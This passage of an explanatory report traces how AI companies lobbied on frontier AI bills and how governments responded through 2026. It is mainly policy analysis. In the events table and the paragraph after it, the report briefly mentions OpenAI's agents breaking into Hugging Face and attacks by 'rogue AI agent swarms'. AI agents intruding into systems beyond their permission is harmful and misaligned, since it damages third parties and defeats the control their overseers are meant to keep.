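| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers with less than $500 million in revenue | Covered if their models are large enough | Exempt from most duties | Exempt from most duties |
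| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Law since 2025 | Signed in 2025 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing while Congress tried to agree on one. By then SB 53 closely resembled what the company had asked for in its letters on SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. Anthropic's practices already met most of the requirements.

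OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies from reporting the same facts several times, and it would also have let a voluntary federal agreement substitute for a state law with penalties. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules. Meta also described SB 53 as a step in the right direction, while trade associations that represent large technology companies opposed it.

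OpenAI served Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, with a legal demand for documents, including his private messages about SB 53. Encode, a small advocacy group, had campaigned for the bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. The company said it was investigating whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded groups that criticised it. That might justify asking about Encode's donors, but it does not easily explain the demand for Calvin's messages about the bill.

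Anthropic was slower to commit on the RAISE Act. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, the company had no official position, and Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the lighter version that Hochul signed. Support at that stage is weak evidence of what a company wants, because the outcome has already been decided.

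### The moratorium on state laws

Congress nearly stopped both bills while California and New York were writing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The budget bill set no federal AI safety standard to replace those laws.

In an article for *The New York Times* that June, Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was changing too quickly for a ten-year freeze, and that it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal disclosure standard instead, and was willing to let it override state laws once it was in place.

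The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI was less direct: it had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws, and Altman told senators in May that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be very difficult. The companies' complaint was fair, because some states had already passed differing AI laws, but the ban would have removed strict laws as well as inconsistent ones.

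Senate supporters tied the ban on state AI regulation to federal money for broadband, then tried to shorten it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei probably had little effect on the margin, because Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. His opposition still suggests that Anthropic was not simply trying to escape state regulation, since a company with only that aim would have welcomed the ban or kept quiet.

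### Who pays for a catastrophe

Disclosure laws like SB 53 barely address who must pay if a model causes a disaster. In April 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from being sued over critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have this protection if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

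The exception for recklessness does not cover negligence. A reckless company knows of a serious danger and ignores it, while a negligent one fails to take the care that a sensible company would. Suppose a developer never thinks to test whether its model can help with a certain kind of attack, although its competitors all do, and someone then uses the model to kill 200 people. Under ordinary law the victims' families could argue that the developer was negligent, but under SB 3444 they would probably have to prove that it knew of the danger.

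OpenAI said the Illinois bill's approach focused on serious harm while letting people and businesses in the state use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. A more general argument for limiting liability is that a company that might lose everything in one lawsuit may not offer a useful product at all. This is partly why Congress limited the liability of nuclear companies in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But that act also makes the companies share the cost of an accident, whereas the Illinois bill required only reports from developers.

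Anthropic opposed SB 3444, saying that transparency should come with accountability. The bill would have helped protect a company from liability if it published a safety plan, whereas Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 wanted a poor plan to count against a company after a disaster. Anthropic took the same side in 2024, in April 2026 and in Amodei's essay that November, which makes liability one of its most consistent positions. This position is also harder to explain commercially, since a successful lawsuit could cost Anthropic far more than any reporting rule.

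### The companies' positions side by side

The table shows each company's position on the six main texts. "Unclear" means the company was silent, took no definite position of its own, or left the argument to a trade association.

| | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Ban on state laws | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear | Sought amendments, then cautiously supported | Supported | Raised concerns, then supported | Opposed | Opposed |
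| OpenAI | Sought amendments | Opposed | Sought changes | Supported the final version | Unclear, but wanted relief from state laws | Supported |
| Google | Sought amendments | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly supported | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Opposed | Mildly favourable | Unclear | Reportedly supported | Unclear |
| xAI | Founded in 2023 | Supported by Musk | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

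These entries do not show how much effort each company made. They list Musk's single post about SB 1047 beside letters that took lawyers weeks to write, and they leave out most private lobbying. Support also meant different things depending on the bill, since SB 53 imposed duties and SB 3444 offered a way to avoid them.

A company's opposition to one bill is weak evidence of its motives, because a company can sincerely want a federal licensing agency and still think a state law is a mistake. Its positions on a series of bills are better evidence, particularly if it gives a different reason each time but always prefers the rule that would come later, require less of it or replace state laws.

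OpenAI's record fits that pattern fairly well until 2026. It argued in Europe that its models were not high risk, and in the United States that California should leave the matter to Congress, that federal approval of new models would be disastrous, and that Illinois should limit lawsuits. Each position has a reasonable argument behind it, but together they are hard to reconcile with Altman's request for an agency that could shut a company out of the business. OpenAI departed from the pattern when it signed the European code and when it supported California's two laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

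Anthropic, by contrast, cautiously supported SB 1047 and also supported SB 53 while they were still bills, and it opposed both the ban on state laws and the liability shield. But it also consistently tried to reduce officials' power to act before a disaster, and the duties it accepted were mostly things it already did. One would expect this from a company that wants its rivals to match its safety practices, whether for the public's benefit, its own, or both. Its response to these bills doesn't show whether it would accept a law that forced it to change its plans.

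Google and Meta had asked for less in the first place, so neither contradicted itself by opposing SB 1047. Their opposition does count against the idea that large AI companies generally welcome regulation as a barrier to smaller ones, because both are among the richest companies in the industry and could easily have afforded the bill's requirements.

### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were also trying to influence who would be elected to write the next bills. They mostly used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

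The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

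The Brockmans' gift was personal, so it does not prove what OpenAI's policy is. But Brockman is the company's president, and he signed the White House accord and co-wrote its November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. A person can support both a light national law and limits that laboratories agree among themselves, a combination that would leave the companies in control of the strictest rules.

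On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Two former members of Congress had founded the group to counter Leading the Future, and it supports super PACs in both parties. An Anthropic spokesperson said the money could not be used to influence elections, as 中财网's *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026) reported in July. A gift that pays for lobbying can still free other donors' money for campaigns, so such a restriction matters less than it seems. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

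Estimates of the total differ because some count spending and others count donations. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The recipients may save that money or spend it on something other than congressional races.

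Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI figures and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state rules and punish legislators who promote them. Their clearest target was Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. The table gives Sataua's figures for what the two networks spent in his primary and in four closely watched general elections.

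| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Most or all of $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
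| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The network that Anthropic funds outspent its opponent by nearly two to one in New York and still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote against regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A legislator in another state might still notice that writing an AI bill could bring an $8 million campaign against them.

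After the primaries the super PACs became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the change to a backlash from both parties. By late October only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group said this broke disclosure rules.

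Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that backing likely winners rewards friendly legislators and makes a political group look more powerful than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, reported that about 92 percent of its candidates had won. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

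In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Democrats won control of Congress the following month, and Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped them in important races. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day.

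People may oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, so their opposition doesn't necessarily mean they support testing frontier models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's influence on the congressional results is unclear. In one poll they cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named government corruption and the cost of living.

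## How governments have responded

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to test their models, allow audits or report accidents. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, more than three and a half years after Altman asked the Senate to license AI developers. Politicians have responded to the companies in very different ways. Senators thanked them for asking to be regulated, and President Biden ordered them to report their test results. President Trump called their warnings a hoax and then had them sign a voluntary accord. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed outlawing the technology they were trying to build.

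### A warm welcome in the Senate

Altman's hearing on 16 May 2023 was unusually friendly. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, called it "historic" and said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He said many senators had built their careers on the idea that the economy thrives when government stays out of the way, but he was now hearing "stop me before I innovate again".

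Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they could. After Altman described the licensing agency he proposed, the two had a partly joking exchange about who should run it. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then invited the company to help choose its own regulator by asking whether anyone else could do it, and Altman offered to send some names.

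At the hearing, Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee, and he asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles" around a new agency that lacked money and scientists. The senators welcomed the request for regulation but had not agreed on what to do.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which developers of advanced models would need a licence from an independent body, and people harmed by AI could sue the developers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed it at a hearing a few days later, but it never became law. Two years later the senators introduced a narrower bill, under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced models. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least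 $1 million a day. The bill resembled what Amodei had asked the same two senators for in July 2023. It had not reached a vote by September 2026.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023, at which executives, researchers and campaigners briefed senators in private. He asked the guests at the first one, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that all of them had raised their hands. The question was broad enough that someone who wanted a licensing agency and someone who wanted a few safety guidelines could both say yes.

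The forums led to a May 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and building safeguards around it. There was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the report contained little about guardrails and mentioned data centres once. They had urged Schumer in June 2023 to meet in public. They think secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data, because the press and the public could not see why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in public and their framework also failed.

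### Biden's reporting rule

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that made some of the companies' voluntary promises mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industries important to national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it was protecting the model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

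The order required less than Altman or Amodei had requested. A company had to report its test results but could release the model regardless of what they were. Biden could not have created a licensing agency alone, because a president can only use powers that Congress has already granted. His administration therefore asked legislators to do more. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

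Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended compulsory reporting, but the government body that tested models by agreement with their developers continued under a new name. The episode supports the companies' argument that only legislation can give them stable rules, since a company that had built its safety procedures around the order would have seen the requirement disappear after fifteen months.

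### Trump's rejection

The Trump administration was suspicious of the requests from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a massive established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That is a fair question, and the answer depends on the proposal, but the administration went on to oppose binding rules in general.

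The Trump administration also tried to remove state AI laws. After the Senate voted down a ban on such laws in July 2025, Trump pursued the same goal by executive order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California and New York could keep enforcing theirs unless a judge stopped them.

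The Trump administration has become more worried about AI's national security risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, officials had spent months dismissing those risks and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. In June, Trump signed the order that asks companies to show the government their most powerful models before release.

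In September, Trump went back to rejecting the warnings outright. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk also called for more oversight. The next day, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). On Monday he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes the posts.

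Trump also asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks had been making almost the opposite complaint, that big laboratories could easily absorb the costs of regulation and would benefit from them. Both complaints cannot be true of the same rule. Trump is right that companies do not ask for rules they expect to destroy them. AT&T and Philip Morris expected to do well under the regulation they asked for, and Amodei has never proposed that Anthropic stop building AI.

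Trump objects to general rules but not to all government control. In the same posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. A president who can restrict a company whenever he chooses has more freedom without a law, because a law would set out when he may act and let the company appeal. Amodei's November proposal for a defined procedure would therefore take power from the White House as well as the companies.

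Basu (2026) suggests in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also sees the AI boom as his own achievement and the calls for caution as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Several of Trump's allies already believed the alarm was manufactured. Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election.

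### An accord in place of a law

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump met Amodei and five other industry leaders to sign the White House Accord. Amodei signed it although he wanted a law binding every frontier company and the accord set no penalty for breaking it. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

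Trump asked Congress for one piece of AI legislation that day, a law that would change the term "AI" to "Super Intelligence". He had already ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name.

There is little sign that the Accord reduced demand for a law, as a voluntary programme can if people believe it will work. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes a Reuters poll, published in October, in which most voters wanted the government to write new regulations for AI and thought that neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. It also reports that House Democrats wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the same month. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend.

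### Bills that go further than the companies asked

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Amodei and Altman want their companies to keep building more capable models under supervision, which the bill would forbid.

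The hardest part of such a law is the list of traits. A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would be useless, so the law has to cover traits that inspectors can see earlier. But today's models already have many of the abilities that might lead to superintelligence, such as writing software and working for hours without help. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Russell faced the same difficulty in his 2023 testimony.

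In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. More moderate Democrats are interested too. In a letter released on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the party's leaders to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). This is close to Amodei's aim of preventing full recursive self-improvement, though a ban would need to define "full". AI already does a large share of the programming at the leading companies, and a law could forbid that work, permit all of it, or permit it only if people review the results.

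Sanders has also proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies and use its votes to block decisions that would hurt the public. He argues that the public should own part of the industry because companies trained their models on people's writing, art and social media posts. Trump, who rejects mandatory safety rules, said in June that he would soon discuss government stakes with the companies, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A stake would give the government influence over each company's decisions, but also a financial reason to favor the companies' rapid growth.

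### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei and OpenAI published their latest proposals, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

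In Britain, Burnham's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the promise that July. No bill followed, and in early 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. A parliamentary committee called for a bill again in September 2026, but *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

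There is a good argument for this order, since most frontier companies are American or Chinese and a British law would do little to slow a race between them. The G20 includes both countries, so an agreement there could cover foreign competitors that a national law would miss. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks an agreement. Britain would be waiting on governments that have their own reasons to avoid limits, including that of an American president who opposes mandatory rules. Meanwhile, it could have required companies that sell AI in Britain to disclose their tests and incidents, as California does, without giving up the compact.

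### Why Congress has not passed a law

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so neither party can usually pass one alone. Republican leaders have also left the subject to the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted past the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Trump's support for AI leaders had left Republicans without "any room to maneuver".

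Trump only partly explains why Congress hasn't passed a major AI law. In 2023 and 2024, President Biden wanted Congress to act and Democrats controlled the Senate, but Republicans held the House and no major AI law passed. Congress has also struggled for years to regulate other technology. A bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled despite support in both parties. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked reporters whether Congress had passed a budget, and why anyone thought it would manage to regulate AI.

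The fear of losing to China gives legislators a respectable reason to delay regulating AI. Trump makes this argument most bluntly, but it also appeals to people who take the dangers seriously. It is a weak argument, though, against a rule that only requires developers to report accidents.

Many people also distrust the companies asking for regulation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and ask why legislators should panic when they could use existing laws. Both companies might save a lot of money if they slowed down together, since each buys chips partly to keep up with the other. The danger could still be real, because the same race could be both wasting money and reducing safety. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations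 Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails, as the companies do, but 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

#### The dispute over state laws

Federal preemption has been contentious even among legislators who want to regulate AI. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill would have required large developers to disclose their safety practices and report critical incidents, protected whistleblowers, and set requirements for independent verification organisations. These duties would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

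In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office expected California's law requiring summaries of training data to lapse, along with part of its law on watermarking AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also expected the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", or replaced with national versions.

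The compromise satisfied few people. A House Democratic commission on AI, which Representative Ted Lieu helps lead, rejected the draft the day it appeared, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The largest American trade union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group ARI all opposed overriding state laws. Republicans were divided. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than to Obernolte, for AI legislation, Roll Call reported. The Texas conservative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock judged the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thought the country would be better off without it unless the preemption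 clause was fixed.

The companies are partly responsible for this deadlock. Many in the industry want one national standard to replace state laws, and legislators who oppose that have voted or spoken against bills even though they support duties in them. A federal law that set minimum standards and let states add to them would avoid this problem, and Amodei endorsed roughly this approach in November. But OpenAI and others would not get the single national standard they want most, and the bill might lose some Republican votes. By September Trahan and Obernolte were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

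### What moved officials

The companies asked for regulation throughout these years, but officials acted mainly at certain moments. The table lists the main events and what followed them.

| Event | What officials did soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei testify, May and July 2023 | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Schumer's forums and Biden's order |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, April 2026 | The administration takes security risks more seriously, and Trump signs his June order |
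| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and AI company employees speak out in September | Hawley investigates OpenAI, and he and Blumenthal demand a vote on their bill |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | Trump calls the danger a hoax and then signs the Accord |
| Democrats win Congress, November 2026 | Candidates for Senate leader compete over their plans for AI |

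The order of events does not prove a cause. The release of ChatGPT would probably have led to hearings in 2023 even if Altman had not asked for a licence. But officials sometimes give their reasons for acting. When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, they wrote that the attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. They cited an accident at a company that had asked for regulation, not the company's request. Solender points out that Congress passed its recent large bipartisan laws after crises such as the pandemic. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told ABC News that "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

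Voters have probably influenced governments more than executives have. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 18 to 34, concern rose from 40 to 55 percent in two years. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributed a series of new Democratic bills to pressure from voters worried about AI's effects on their communities.

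Voters and companies want different things, though. People worry about jobs, electricity bills, children and privacy, and in the midterm exit poll 76 percent opposed a new data centre in their community. These concerns would not lead a legislator to propose independent tests for biological weapons. That idea came from researchers and companies like Anthropic, and it now appears in the plans of several leading Democrats. The companies' requests seem to have influenced the content of the bills more than legislators' decisions to write them.

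The information that companies reveal may also influence governments more than the laws they recommend. The announcement of Mythos changed minds in an administration that had ignored Anthropic's policy advice. Amodei's September essay contained far more advice, and Trump attacked it within two days. *National Review*'s Terry wrote on 1 December that Amodei's latest proposals had again met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some Republicans may even have found a rule harder to support because Amodei had proposed it.

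### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses in November, and the contest to lead the Senate is now partly about AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for majority leader. In his letter to both men, Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan from the first day. He wanted outside evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps a select committee with the resources to keep up with the technology.

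Van Hollen replied with a three-part plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). He would bring bipartisan bills to a vote, set up a joint committee of both houses, and have existing committees investigate the industry. The bills would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Schumer has said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres is a priority, and a spokesperson promised that AI would be near the top of the new majority's agenda. Hickok and Rotenberg want whoever wins to hold the hearings in public this time.

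Other Democrats have their own plans. Trahan intends to push for independent testing and clearer liability, Lieu wants every AI system to have a human-operated off switch, and Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio is planning a single "mega" bill on data centres, as Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December. The party could easily spend months choosing among these proposals.

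The larger obstacle is the number of votes in the Senate. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. The table shows what that would allow if every Democrat voted the same way.

| Action | Senate votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings and demand testimony | A majority of the committee | None |
| Pass most bills | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 |

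It is easy to imagine four Republicans in support, since Hawley already has his own bill, but eleven would be much harder to find. Overriding a veto would also take two-thirds of the House, or 290 votes if every member voted. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Parthasarathy was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

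Democrats could try to avoid a veto by adding AI rules to one of the large bills that Congress must pass each year, such as the one authorising military spending. Trump would then have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, mentioned this route to Reuters and said the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". A serious accident would raise it further. But rules passed this way are likely to be short, and leaders often cut disputed clauses to protect the rest of the bill. A reporting requirement therefore has a better chance than a power to block models.

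Committees can hold hearings without Republican votes or the president's signature. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Committees can also demand documents, such as the emails about rushed testing at OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in early December, before the new majority took office, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken his company's advanced chips to China.
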